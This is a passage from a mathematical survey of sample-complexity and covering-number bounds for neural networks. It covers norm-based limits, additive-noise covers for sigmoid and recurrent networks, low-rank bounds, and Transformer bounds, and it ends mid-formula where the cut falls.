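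However, the diagonal network also shatters $w$ points with a margin of $\frac{1}{2}B_x\prod_i s_i$, because it can output either 0 or $B_x\prod_i s_i$ on each of the $w$ unit vectors independently. The activation function is a more serious limitation, because ordinary networks apply a ReLU to each unit separately instead of taking a maximum over the whole layer.

### One hidden layer: spectral and Frobenius limits

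Vardi and colleagues prove a lower bound for ordinary ReLU networks $A_2\,\sigma(A_1x)$ with one output and $w$ hidden units. If the only limits are on the spectral norms and the input length, these networks can shatter

$$c\,w\left(\frac{s_1s_2B_x}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

points with a clearance of $\varepsilon$, where $c$ is a constant. The theorem requires enough input dimensions and a small enough $\varepsilon$. Without the ReLU, the networks would be linear functions and could shatter only about $(s_1s_2B_x/\varepsilon)^2$ points at any width.

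A random matrix shows where the factor $w$ comes from. Let $Q$ be a $w$-by-$w$ matrix whose entries are $1/\sqrt w$ or $-1/\sqrt w$ at random. Its expected spectral norm stays below a constant as $w$ grows. Let the inputs be the $w$ standard unit vectors, and let every output weight be $1/\sqrt w$. Without an activation function, the squares of the $w$ outputs sum to at most $\|Q\|^2$, so only a few outputs can be large. If each unit takes the absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute, every output is exactly 1 and the squares sum to $w$. The absolute value removes the cancellation between positive and negative entries that kept the spectral norm small.

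This rules out the first bound of Kabra and Branson when the hidden matrices vary. Covering a class that shatters $n$ points with a clearance of $\varepsilon$ takes at least $2^n$ functions at any accuracy below $\varepsilon$. The metric entropy on those points must therefore grow in proportion to the width, but the preprint's formula grows only with the logarithm of the width.

A Frobenius limit on the first layer is enough to remove the width. If the activation function has slope at most 1 and is zero at zero, Vardi and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity is at most $\varepsilon$ once $m$ reaches the order of

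$$\left(\frac{\varphi_1s_2B_x}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\ln^3m.$$

Replacing $\varphi_1$ with its largest possible value, $\sqrt w\,s_1$, recovers the lower bound up to logarithms and constants. Earlier Frobenius bounds, such as those from peeling, required positively homogeneous activation functions like the ReLU. This result also covers sigmoids shifted to pass through the origin.

For these networks, the (2,1) norm in the spectral bound is stricter than necessary. If the first layer has 100 rows of equal length, its (2,1) norm is ten times its Frobenius norm, so a bound based on the (2,1) norm requires about 100 times as many examples as one based on the Frobenius norm. The previous section showed that covering every output of a layer requires the (2,1) norm, but these networks combine the hidden units into a single output, which is easier to approximate.

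Even without an explicit penalty, gradient training tends to keep the product $\varphi_1s_2$, and therefore the bound, small. Earlier work found that gradient methods tend to find solutions with a small sum of squared weights when they train ReLU networks with the logistic loss. Rescaling the two layers without changing the function can reduce this sum, at best, to twice the product of their Frobenius norms. For a single output row, the Frobenius and spectral norms are equal.

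Images have a fixed number of pixels, and it is unclear how much this helps. For $d$ input dimensions and a Frobenius limit, Vardi and colleagues construct networks that shatter on the order of

$$\min\left\{wd,\;\frac{\varphi_1s_2B_x}{\varepsilon}\sqrt d\right\}$$

points, up to logarithms, provided that this number is larger than a multiple of $d$. The first term is about the number of weights. For 784 inputs, a wide hidden layer and $\varphi_1s_2B_x/\varepsilon=1{,}000$, the lower bound is about 28,000, while the upper bound is about a million. Vardi and colleagues know of no upper bound that takes advantage of a small $d$ without depending on the width.

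### Smooth activations and shared weights

The argument with the random matrix relies on the kink of the ReLU at zero. If each unit squares its input instead, every entry of the transformed matrix is $1/w$, and its spectral norm is only 1. Vardi and colleagues prove that spectral limits are sufficient for one-hidden-layer networks if the activation function has a power series $\sigma(z)=\sum_{j\ge1}a_jz^j$ that converges quickly enough. The Rademacher complexity is then at most $\varepsilon$ for

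$$m\ge\left(\frac{s_2\,\tilde\sigma(s_1B_x)}{\varepsilon}\right)^2,\qquad\tilde\sigma(z)=\sum_j|a_j|z^j.$$

For squared activations, $\tilde\sigma(s_1B_x)=(s_1B_x)^2$. The bound grows much faster for functions close to the ReLU. Vardi and colleagues consider a smoothed ReLU with a parameter $q$ that controls how sharply it bends, and show that

$$\tilde\sigma(s_1B_x)\le\frac{s_1B_x}2+\frac{q\,(s_1B_x)^2}{\sqrt\pi}\,e^{(qs_1B_x)^2}.$$

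With $s_1B_x=1$, raising $q$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the required number of examples by about 45 million. The bound is still independent of width, but it is of little use for activation functions with sharp bends. The extension to deeper networks covers only activation functions that are powers, such as $z^2$.

Weight sharing also makes limits on the spectral norms sufficient, even with a ReLU. All units in a convolutional layer apply the same filter, each to its own patch of the input, so the rows of the layer's weight matrix cannot vary independently as they do in a random matrix. The filter's Euclidean norm is at most the spectral norm of the whole layer. If no input coordinate belongs to more than $O$ patches, $2O(s_1s_2B_x/\varepsilon)^2$ examples are enough. For 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time over a single-channel image of any size, $O=9$.

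If the network instead outputs the maximum over all $n$ patches, the number of examples must grow with $\ln n$. The longer version of *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* shows this with a filter that has a single nonzero weight, whose position among $2^p$ possible ones encodes the labels of $p$ inputs. The filter's norm is 1 for every $p$. Each input contains a single 1, placed so that some patch lines it up with the nonzero weight only if that input's label is 1.

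### Distance from initialisation

In the spectral bound, $b_i$ can also limit a layer's distance from a reference matrix, such as its initial weights. In *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, Magen and Shamir (2023) show that limiting the Frobenius distance is not enough for a bound that is independent of width. They study functions $x\mapsto f(Ax)$, where $f$ is a fixed function with Lipschitz constant 1 and $A$ lies within a Frobenius distance of $\sqrt2$ from a reference matrix $M$. For any number of points $m$ and any $\varepsilon\le1/2$, there are $M$ and $f$ for which the class shatters $m$ points with margin $\varepsilon$, even though the spectral norm of $M$ is only $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$.

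$M$ can identify the input while one additional weight stores all the labels.

1. Let $x_i=(e_i,1)/\sqrt2$, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th standard unit vector in $m$ dimensions. Every input has length 1, and they all share the last coordinate.

2. Let $M$ connect the $i$-th coordinate to the $i$-th unit with weight $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. On input $x_i$, unit $i$ then has the value $2\varepsilon$.

3. Add $2^m$ more units, one for each possible list of labels. To store a list $y$, set the weight from the last coordinate to the unit for $y$ to $\sqrt2$. That unit now has the value 1 on every input.

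4. The layer's output identifies both $i$ and $y$, so $f$ can return $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ according to the $i$-th label in $y$. Any two layer outputs with different labels differ by at least $2\varepsilon$ in some entry, so $f$ has slope at most 1 between them and extends to all vectors with the same Lipschitz constant.

The distance from $M$ is $\sqrt2$ for any number of points. If the reference matrix were zero, the $m$ weights that identify the inputs would count towards the limit too, and their Frobenius norm grows like $\sqrt m$.

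This is consistent with the spectral bound because the layer has more than $2^m$ units, which makes the factor $\ln(2w^2)$ in the metric entropy grow in proportion to $m$. The example shows that some logarithmic dependence on width is unavoidable for a nonzero reference matrix and a general activation function.

A class that shatters many points can still be learnable. Magen and Shamir give a similar example in which $f$ is convex and serves as the loss. For some matrices in the class, the average loss on the sample can be far from the expected loss, however many examples there are. Stochastic gradient descent still finds a matrix whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after at most $2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or 200 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The negative result therefore applies to guarantees that hold for every function in the class at once, which include all the covering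 bounds here.

With a zero reference matrix, Magen and Shamir obtain a positive result for deep networks. It needs a Frobenius limit only on the first layer, and spectral limits on the rest. A matrix with Frobenius norm at most $\varphi_1$ has at most $(\varphi_1/\tau)^2$ singular values above $\tau$. Removing the smaller ones changes the layer's output by at most $\tau B_x$, and what remains depends on the input only through $(\varphi_1/\tau)^2$ numbers. Everything above the first layer is a function of those numbers with Lipschitz constant at most $s_2\cdots s_L$, and the class of all such functions has a finite metric entropy. With

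$$T=\frac{\varphi_1\,s_2\cdots s_L\,B_x}{\varepsilon},$$

the Rademacher complexity is at most $\varepsilon$ once $m\ge T^{\,cT^2}$ for some constant $c$.

Neither depth nor width appears in this condition, but even if $c$ were 1, $T=10$ would require $10^{100}$ examples. The number grows exponentially because the bound treats the upper layers as an arbitrary Lipschitz function. Magen and Shamir show that, for a suitable Lipschitz function, the class shatters a number of points exponential in $T^2$. With one hidden layer and an activation function that acts on each unit separately, the bound of Vardi and colleagues requires only about $T^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

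Magen and Shamir extend that better result to deeper networks with a zero reference matrix. Their bound is independent of width, but it multiplies the Frobenius norms of all the hidden layers and most of the spectral norms, and it contains a power of $\ln m$ whose exponent grows with depth. For a nonzero reference matrix, they remove the dependence on width only for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. They leave open whether this is possible for the ReLU. The best ReLU bound they cite depends logarithmically on the width and the input dimension.

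## Covers for networks with noise between layers and unbounded weights

The norm-based bounds all assume bounded weights. For sigmoid networks with unbounded weights, the only bound so far comes from the pseudo-dimension and is of order $(Pu)^2$. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani obtain a much smaller one by adding a little random noise to the output of each layer. In general, small covers of the separate layers don't guarantee a small cover of the whole network, and the noise solves this problem.

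### Two small covers can compose into a large one

The functions $x\mapsto ax$, with $a$ and $x$ between 0 and 1, have a cover of $\lceil1/(2\varepsilon)\rceil$ functions, which is five at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The single function $y\mapsto1/y$ covers itself. But composing the two gives the functions $x\mapsto1/(ax)$, which have no finite cover at any accuracy. For any finite set of these functions, let $a^*$ be the smallest weight. Any weight $a$ with $1/a>1/a^*+\varepsilon$ gives a function that exceeds every function in the set by more than $\varepsilon$ at every point. For example, the weights 0.01 and 0.001 differ by only 0.009, but at $x=0.5$ they give outputs of 200 and 2,000.

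This example needs unbounded outputs, but the problem also occurs with bounded ones. Let the first class contain every function that moves each input by at most 0.005, and let the second contain the threshold functions, which jump from 0 to 1 at some point. At accuracy 0.01, one function covers the first class. On 20 points, the thresholds produce only 21 patterns. Now place the 20 points between 0 and 0.005. A function in the first class can move each point independently, either up to at least 0.005 or down to at most 0, and a threshold at 0.0025 then separates the two groups. The compositions therefore produce all $2^{20}$ patterns, more than a million, and a cover at any accuracy below 1/2 needs a separate function for each.

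We can bound the covering number of a composition using the two classes' separate complexities if the values passed from the first class to the second come from a finite set. Two functions in the first class that are close enough then agree exactly, so they pass identical inputs to the second class. If the first class produces $N_1$ patterns on $m$ points, the covering number of the composition is at most $N_1$ times that of the second class on $mN_1$ points.

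For continuous values, the usual solution is to assume that the functions in the second class are Lipschitz. The function $1/y$ has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero, but if we restrict $a$ and $x$ to $[0.1,1]$, its slope is at most 10,000 and the compositions have a finite cover again. Fathollah Pour (2022), in the master's thesis *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes of Functions*, points out that a larger Lipschitz constant requires a finer cover of the first class. In this example, an accuracy of 0.1 in the composition requires an accuracy of 0.00001 in the first class, which takes 45,000 functions.

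The Lipschitz constant of a layer grows with its weights, so the assumption rules out layers with unbounded weights. A sigmoid unit with very large weights is almost a threshold function, as in the second example.

### What the noise changes

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$ to the output of every unit. (Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani write $\sigma$ for $\tau$, but here $\sigma$ is the activation function.) The output of a layer is now random, so we have to compare probability distributions. The total variation distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

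$$d_{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_B|\mu(B)-\nu(B)|.$$

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Without noise, any two different outputs are at distance 1, however close they are. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$, two outputs $a$ and $b$ become overlapping Gaussians, and their distance is at most $\|a-b\|/(2\tau)$. If $\tau=0.1$ and the outputs differ by 0.01, the distance is at most 0.05.

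Total variation is useful because applying the same function $h$ to two random quantities never increases the distance between them, however steep $h$ is. This is the data processing inequality. It holds because any event concerning $h(y)$ is also an event concerning $y$, so it was already included when we took the largest difference in probability over all events.

In the second example, with $\tau=0.1$, moving an input by 0.005 changes the distribution of the noisy input by at most 0.025. The probability of an output of 1 therefore also changes by at most 0.025, whatever the threshold. Averaging over the noise turns the jump into a smooth curve with a slope of at most $0.4/\tau$.

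### Building the cover

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani cover the average output of a noisy sigmoid network in four steps.

1. Cover the first layer in the ordinary $\ell_2$ distance, using the pseudo-dimension of each unit as in Anthony and Bartlett's theorem. After we add the noise, an accuracy of $\delta$ in the ordinary distance becomes $\delta/(2\tau)$ in total variation.

2. Cover each later layer in total variation. This cover has to work for every distribution of noisy inputs, and not just for $m$ fixed points.

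3. Join the layers. Let $f$ be the part of the network already covered and $h$ the next layer. Choose $\hat f$ from the first cover, within $\eta$ of $f$. By the data processing inequality, $h(\hat f(x))$ is within $\eta$ of $h(f(x))$. Then choose $\hat h$ from the second cover, within $\eta'$ of $h$. By the triangle inequality, $\hat h(\hat f(x))$ is within $\eta+\eta'$ of $h(f(x))$.

4. Average over the noise. If two distributions on the cube $[0,1]^k$ are at distance $\eta$, they share a part with probability $1-\eta$. Only the remaining probability $\eta$ can make their means differ, and no two points of the cube are more than $\sqrt k$ apart. The average outputs therefore differ by at most $\eta\sqrt k$.

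If each of the $L$ layers gets an error of $\varepsilon/(L\sqrt k)$ in total variation, the average outputs lie within $\varepsilon$.

Step 2 is the hardest, because a layer with unlimited weights has no finite cover of this kind without noise. If a unit's weight vector has length $R$, the noise in its inputs gives its weighted sum a standard deviation of at least $\tau R$, so the sum lands between $-u$ and $u$ with probability at most $0.8u/(\tau R)$. For $\tau=0.1$, $R=10{,}000$ and $u=5$, this is 0.4 percent. Outside that range, the sigmoid is within 0.01 of 0 or 1. Making the weights larger hardly changes the distribution of the output, so beyond some length only the direction of the weight vector matters, and a finite grid of directions and lengths is enough.

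The printed proof divides by $R$ twice in this calculation. Dividing only once changes the factor $1/(\varepsilon^{3/2}\tau^2)$ in the bound below to $1/(\varepsilon^2\tau^3)$. These powers are inside a logarithm, so the form of the bound stays the same.

### The bound

Let $n_0,\dots,n_L$ be the numbers of inputs, units in each layer and outputs, so $n_L=k$, and let $q_i=5L\sqrt k\,n_{i-1}/(\varepsilon\tau)$. For the class $\mathcal H$ of averaged networks, Corollary 28 of Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani states

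$$\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal H,m)\le n_0n_1\ln\frac{e\,m\,L\sqrt k}{2\varepsilon\tau}+\sum_{i=2}^{L}n_{i-1}n_i\ln\!\left(\frac{30\,(L\sqrt k)^{3/2}\,n_{i-1}^{5/2}}{\varepsilon^{3/2}\tau^2}\sqrt{\ln(q_i-1)}\,\ln q_i\right).$$

Each product $n_{i-1}n_i$ is the number of weights in a layer. The metric entropy is therefore of order

$$P\ln\frac{m\,w\,L\,k}{\varepsilon\,\tau},$$

and no weight norm appears. The sample size $m$ enters only through the first layer, whose inputs have no noise.

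The depth also appears inside the logarithm. In total variation, the layers' errors only add, so the bound has no term like the $L\ln V$ in the Lipschitz approach.

For the 88,500-weight sigmoid network from the earlier sections, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $m=60{,}000$ and $\tau=0.05$, the corollary gives a bound of about 1.7 million for any weights, compared with 2.6 million from the Lipschitz bound with $V=10$.

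One can also cover the first few layers in the ordinary distance with any existing bound, add noise, and use total variation only for the layers above. This allows a network with small weights to feed into sigmoid layers with unbounded weights, which a Lipschitz assumption on the whole network would rule out.

### Why a noise level of $10^{-240}$ is enough

Dividing $\tau$ by ten adds only $\ln10\approx2.3$ to the entropy for each first-layer weight and about 4.6 for each later weight. In the example, lowering the noise from 0.05 to $10^{-240}$ raises the bound from 1.7 million to 56 million, which is still millions of times smaller than the pseudo-dimension.

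One can also think of the noise as limiting how many digits a unit can pass on. An output between 0 and 1 with noise $\tau$ carries about $\log_2(1/\tau)$ reliable binary digits, or about 800 for $\tau=10^{-240}$. The networks with the largest known VC-dimension store their labels in the digits of single numbers, so even tiny noise limits how many labels they can hold.

On networks trained on MNIST, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani found that noise of $10^{-240}$ was enough for their bound to improve on the other covering bounds. Part of this advantage comes from covering the ten outputs together, whatever the weights are, while the norm-based, Lipschitz and pseudo-dimension bounds cover each output separately. For the one-output network above, the Lipschitz bound with $V=10$ is much smaller than 56 million.

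Noise this small has no effect on an ordinary computer, so in practice the noisy network and the original one are the same. A 64-bit number near 0.7 can't change by less than about $10^{-16}$, so adding $10^{-240}$ leaves it unchanged.

But if we rely on finite precision, we can get a simpler bound by counting the networks with rounded weights. With 64 bits per weight, the metric entropy is at most $64P\ln2\approx44P$, which is 3.9 million for the example. This bound holds without noise and for any activation function, including the ReLU. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, Corollary 28 gives a smaller number only if $\tau$ is above about $10^{-11}$. The result for $10^{-240}$ shows how weakly Corollary 28 depends on the noise, but it is not the best bound for a network that runs on a standard computer.

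### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same block of layers to each element together with the block's previous output. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023), in *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning*, study sigmoid blocks with $P$ unbounded weights applied to sequences of length $T$.

Without noise, the number of examples needed to learn such networks can grow in proportion to $PT$. Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag had proved a lower bound of this order for the VC-dimension, and Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani extend it to the ramp loss. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best network in the class, a learner needs at least a constant times $PT/\varepsilon^2$ examples. With Gaussian noise in the block, the number is at most of order

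$$\frac{P\ln\frac{PT}{\varepsilon\tau}+\ln\frac1\delta}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to a doubly logarithmic term. Going from sequences of 1,000 elements to sequences of a million multiplies the lower bound for noise-free networks by 1,000. In the noisy bound, it adds only a multiple of $\ln1{,}000\approx6.9$ per weight.

Earlier proofs unfolded the recurrent network into a feedforward one with $T$ copies of the block and covered each copy as if it had its own weights, so their bounds grow at least linearly with $T$. The new proof covers the block only once. Suppose $\hat f$ is within $\eta$ of $f$ in total variation for every distribution of inputs. Then $\hat f(f(x))$ is within $\eta$ of $f(f(x))$, because both blocks receive the same input. By the data processing inequality, $\hat f(\hat f(x))$ is also within $\eta$ of $\hat f(f(x))$. The error is therefore at most $2\eta$ after two steps and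 at most $T\eta$ after $T$ steps, so a cover of the block at accuracy $\varepsilon/T$ gives a cover of the recurrent network at accuracy $\varepsilon$. Since the entropy of the block depends logarithmically on the accuracy, the finer cover adds only a multiple of $P\ln T$ to the entropy.

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani argue that the logarithm describes actual machines more realistically, again because noise below the machine's precision has no effect. The simpler counting argument leads to the same conclusion, since there are at most $2^{64P}$ recurrent networks with $P$ 64-bit weights, however long the sequences are. The lower bound of order $PT$ must therefore rely on weights with far more digits than computers normally store.

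### Limits of the method

The bound applies to the network's output averaged over the noise, and the training loss in the resulting guarantee must also be computed from that average, which can differ from the output of a single noisy run. For a fixed network, the average approaches the noise-free output as $\tau$ shrinks, but with unbounded weights no single value of $\tau$ makes the two close for every network in the class.

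It is also still a parameter-counting bound. Its value in the example, 1.7 million, is 17 times the entropy of the trivial cover on 60,000 points. The objection from random labels applies fully because the bound contains no norm.

The proof works for any activation function that is bounded, monotone and Lipschitz, but not for the ReLU. If the weights are unbounded, different weights can make a ReLU unit output $0$, $10\tau$, $20\tau$ and so on for the same input. After we add the noise, any two of these outputs still have total variation distance close to 1, so no finite cover exists for step 2. Step 4 also fails, because an unlikely event can change the mean of unbounded outputs by any amount. Ou and Bölcskei bound the covering number of fully connected ReLU networks with unbounded weights and no noise, but they cut off the outputs at a fixed size.

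The 2023 paper leaves extending the noise method to the ReLU as an open problem. The two later papers listed under *Pour, Alireza F* in ML Anthology are instead about choosing between probability distributions while keeping the data private.

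## Bounds that combine parameter counts, norms and properties of the training data

Parameter-counting bounds count every weight, even if most of a matrix has little effect. Norm-based bounds multiply the spectral norms of all the layers, however small the hidden layers' actual outputs are. Trained networks often have structure that both approaches ignore, such as a weight matrix with a few large singular values and many small ones. Recent bounds use such structure to reduce the dependence on width, depth or norms.

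### Splitting a weight matrix by singular value

The singular values $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\cdots$ of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. Ledent and colleagues count parameters for the part of each weight matrix with large singular values and use a norm for the rest. They call this parametric interpolation. Their bounds depend on the same Schatten norms as the lower bound of Golowich and colleagues, but with $p$ at most 2:

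$$\|A\|_{(p)}=\Big(\sum_j\lambda_j^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 0<p\le2.$$

As $p$ approaches 0, the sum $\sum_j\lambda_j^p$ approaches the rank. (For $p<1$ this is only a quasi-norm, because the triangle inequality fails.)

Consider all $w$-by-$w$ matrices with $\|A\|_{(p)}\le M$, applied to inputs of length at most 1.

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and write $A$ as the sum of two matrices, one with the singular values above $\tau$ and one with the others.

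2. Each singular value above $\tau$ adds at least $\tau^p$ to a sum that is at most $M^p$, so there are at most $(M/\tau)^p$ of them. A matrix of rank $r$ has about $2wr$ free parameters. A grid over these parameters has a metric entropy of order $w(M/\tau)^p$, up to logarithms.

3. The remaining singular values are at most $\tau$, so their squares sum to at most $w\tau^2$. A norm-based cover of this part has a metric entropy of order $w\tau^2/\varepsilon^2$. A Frobenius limit is enough here because the cover controls the largest error in any single output, and not the Euclidean length of the whole error.

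4. A higher threshold lowers the parameter count and raises the norm-based part. The two balance at $\tau=M^{p/(p+2)}\varepsilon^{2/(p+2)}$, which gives
$$\ln N\lesssim w\left(\frac M\varepsilon\right)^{2p/(p+2)}.$$

Suppose $w=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and the singular values are $1,\frac14,\frac19,\frac1{16},\ldots$ If we ignore constants and logarithms, counting all the parameters gives an entropy of a million, and using the Frobenius norm for the whole matrix gives about 1.1 million. Counting parameters for the four largest singular values and using the norm for the rest gives about 11,600. The formula in step 4 gives about 75,000 at the best $p$, because it treats every small singular value as if it were as large as $\tau$.

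### The bound for deep networks

To cover a deep network, Ledent and colleagues cover one layer after another, as in the spectral bound. The next layer depends on the Euclidean length of the error, which can be $\sqrt w$ times the largest error in a single output, so this step adds a further power of the width. Let

$$r_i(p)=\sum_j\left(\frac{\lambda_j(A_i)}{s_i}\right)^p,$$

where $s_i$ is the actual spectral norm of $A_i$. This is a soft version of the rank, in which small singular values count for less than large ones. For a common $p$, activation functions with slope at most 1, and inputs of length at most $B_x$, the gap between training and test error is of order $\sqrt{Q/m}$ with

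$$Q=L\left(\frac{L\,B_x\prod_js_j}{\gamma}\right)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}w^{1+\frac p{p+2}}\,\sum_{i=1}^Lr_i(p)^{\frac2{p+2}},$$

up to logarithms and a separate term of order $L^3$.

At $p=0$ the product of norms disappears, and $r_i(0)$ is the rank. If every layer has rank $r$, then $Q=wrL^2$, compared with $w^2L^2$ for ordinary parameter counting. One factor of $L$ comes from summing over the layers and the other from the logarithm of the product of norms. For five layers of width 1,000 and rank 20, $Q$ falls from 25 million to 500,000. A simpler argument for this case removes the $L^3$ term.

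At $p=2$ the soft rank is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm $\varphi_i$ to the spectral norm, and with equal norms in all layers

$$Q=L^3w^{3/2}\,\frac{B_x\prod_js_j}{\gamma}\,\frac\varphi s.$$

This is $\sqrt L$ times the geometric mean of two older quantities, not the spectral bound itself. The first quantity, $L^2w^2$, comes from parameter counting, and the second, $L^3w\,(B_x\prod_js_j/\gamma)^2(\varphi/s)^2$, comes from the PAC-Bayesian version of the spectral bound. A geometric mean is never below the smaller of two numbers, so $p=2$ cannot improve on both. Smaller values of $p$ can, because they reduce the effect of the norms and still take advantage of small singular values. If the factor in large brackets is a million, it contributes a factor of a million to $Q$ at $p=2$ but only about 12 at $p=0.2$.

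The theorem holds for all values of $p$ at once, and $p can differ between layers, so one can choose the values after training. The theorem also allows reference matrices, but zero is usually the best choice because the difference between a low-rank matrix and its random initial weights generally has full rank.

Low rank is a plausible assumption for deep networks trained with weight decay. For a network without activation functions, Zhen Dai, Mina Karzand and Nathan Srebro showed that the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given matrix $A$ with $L$ layers is $L\sum_j\lambda_j^{2/L}$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the singular values of $A$. At this minimum, every layer has the singular values $\lambda_j^{1/L}$. Weight decay on the layers is therefore equivalent to a Schatten penalty on $A$ with $p=2/L$, which approaches a penalty on the rank as the depth grows. Similar results exist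 for networks with activation functions under some conditions, but many of them show low rank in the outputs of the hidden layers rather than in the weights.

### Experiments with low-rank networks

Ledent and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with three nonlinear hidden layers of 300 to 700 units. To encourage low rank, they put four linear layers before each nonlinear one and used the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at or above 90 percent. As width increased, their bounds grew more slowly than the older ones.

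For CIFAR-10, they trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, limited all spectral norms to 1, and varied the width of the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000. With moderate fixed values of $p$, their bounds grew in proportion to the width up to about 300, stayed nearly constant up to 700, and then rose again. The test error also changed little between widths of about 300 and 700, while the parameter-counting bound kept growing in proportion to the width. The values of $p$ that minimised the bound for the widest network were often 0 for the convolutional layers, which have few weights and large spectral norms, and higher for the fully connected layers.

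The plots show only the main term of each bound, without constants or logarithms. In the full theorem for fully connected networks, these factors multiply the main term by more than 50,000 for the MNIST networks. The experiments therefore support the bound's dependence on width but don't show that the bound is informative. Ledent and colleagues state that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively. The networks were also designed to have low rank, so the results may not carry over to ordinary training.

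### Loss augmentation

The product $B_xs_1\cdots s_{i-1}$ in the spectral bound is a worst-case limit on the length of the inputs to layer $i$. The actual lengths on the training data are often much smaller, but we can't simply replace the product with them, because the cover has to work for every network in a class fixed in advance, and other networks in that class may have much larger activations.

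Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma solved this problem in 2019 by changing the loss, a technique known as loss augmentation. Ledent and colleagues use a simple case of it for the length of the network's inputs:

1. Choose a limit $b$. Define a new loss that equals the ramp loss if the input has length at most $b$, and 1 otherwise.

2. The new loss is never smaller than the ramp loss, so a bound on its mean also bounds the test error.

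3. For inputs longer than $b$, the new loss is 1 for every network. The cover therefore only has to approximate the networks on inputs of length at most $b$.

4. If every training input has length at most $b$, the new training loss equals the old one. The measured maximum can then replace the worst-case limit, at the cost of a union bound over possible values of $b$.

For hidden layers, the loss must rise gradually, for example between $b$ and $2b$. Their outputs depend on the weights, so with a sharp limit a tiny change in the weights could make the loss jump to 1.

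Wei and Ma also measured how strongly the later layers react to changes instead of relying on worst-case limits. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter's PAC-Bayesian bound likewise uses measured quantities. In 2020, Wei and Ma went further with the all-layer margin, which accounts for the network's confidence at every layer, not just at the output. For convolutional networks, Ledent and colleagues replaced the length of a layer's whole input with the largest length of any single image patch.

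Ledent and colleagues use loss augmentation in their 2025 bound to replace $B_x\prod_js_j$ in the term for layer $i$ with $b_{i-1}\,s_i\cdots s_L$, where $b_{i-1}$ is the larger of 1 and the greatest length of that layer's inputs on the training data. This removes only the norms of the layers before $i$. If ten layers have spectral norm 2 and all measured lengths are 1, the factor falls from 1,024 to 2 for the last layer but stays at 1,024 for the first. At $p=2$, where these factors enter $Q$ to the first power, their sum falls from 10,240 to 2,046. The dependence on depth is still exponential unless the spectral norms are close to 1.

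### Transformers

Sakai and Imaizumi extend parametric interpolation to Transformers. Their model has $L$ blocks, each with three $w$-by-$w$ matrices. The query-key matrix determines how much each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the third matrix belongs to a feedforward layer. After both the attention and feedforward stages, the model shortens any token vector longer than 1 to length 1.

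If all spectral norms are below fixed limits, the gap for inputs of $T$ tokens is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mT)}m}\;\sum_W\|W\|_{(p)}^{\frac p{p+2}}\,(C^LL)^{\frac p{p+2}}\,w^{\frac{p+1}{p+2}},$$

up to smaller terms, where the sum is over all $3L$ matrices and $C$ depends on the limits. One can again choose $p$ after training, separately for each matrix. This is useful because attention matrices often have a lower effective rank than feedforward ones. At $p=0$ the number of examples needed is of order $wrL^2$ for matrices of rank $r$, as in a fully connected network.

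The main improvement is in the dependence on depth. The earlier Transformer bound by Benjamin Edelman and colleagues contains the factor $C^L$, which is 4,096 for $C=2$ and 12 blocks. In the new bound with $p=0.5$, this factor becomes $C^{L/5}$, or about 5. The earlier bound depends on the width only through a logarithm and the (2,1) norms of the matrices, while the new one has an explicit factor of at least $\sqrt w$. For a length-preserving matrix, the width factor is $w$ in both bounds. But for a matrix with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, the (2,1) norm is 1, and the new bound still contains $\sqrt w$. The new bound also depends on the number of tokens through $\ln T$, whereas an earlier bound by Jacob Trauger and Ambuj Tewari does not depend on the number of tokens.

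Sakai and Imaizumi computed the main factors of their bound and of Edelman's for BERT Miniatures, a set of small pretrained language models of different sizes. Their factors grew considerably more slowly than Edelman's with both depth and width. The comparison covers only growth rates, not the complete bounds. The theorem also covers only one attention head per block and no shortcut connections, whereas BERT models generally have several heads and use shortcuts.

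### A separate complexity for each trained network

A covering number describes a whole class, so it gives the same value to simple and complicated networks in that class. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, instead assign a complexity to each network $f$. They choose a probability distribution $\pi$ over the networks before seeing the data, and define the pointwise dimension of $f$ as

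$$\ln\frac1{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))},$$

where $B(f,\varepsilon)$ is the set of all networks within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. For losses in $[0,1]$, the gap is at most a constant times

$$\inf_{\varepsilon}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(1/\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))\big)}m}\right\}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\ln(2m)/\delta)}m}$$

for every network at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Covering numbers are the special case in which $\pi$ gives equal probability to each of the $N$ members of a cover. Every network $f$ is then within $\varepsilon$ of at least one member, so its pointwise dimension is at most $\ln N$. If $\pi$ instead gives more probability to some regions, the bound is smaller for networks there and larger for the others.

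For fully connected networks, Li and Xu show that the gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^L(n_i+n_{i-1})\,d_{i-1}},$$

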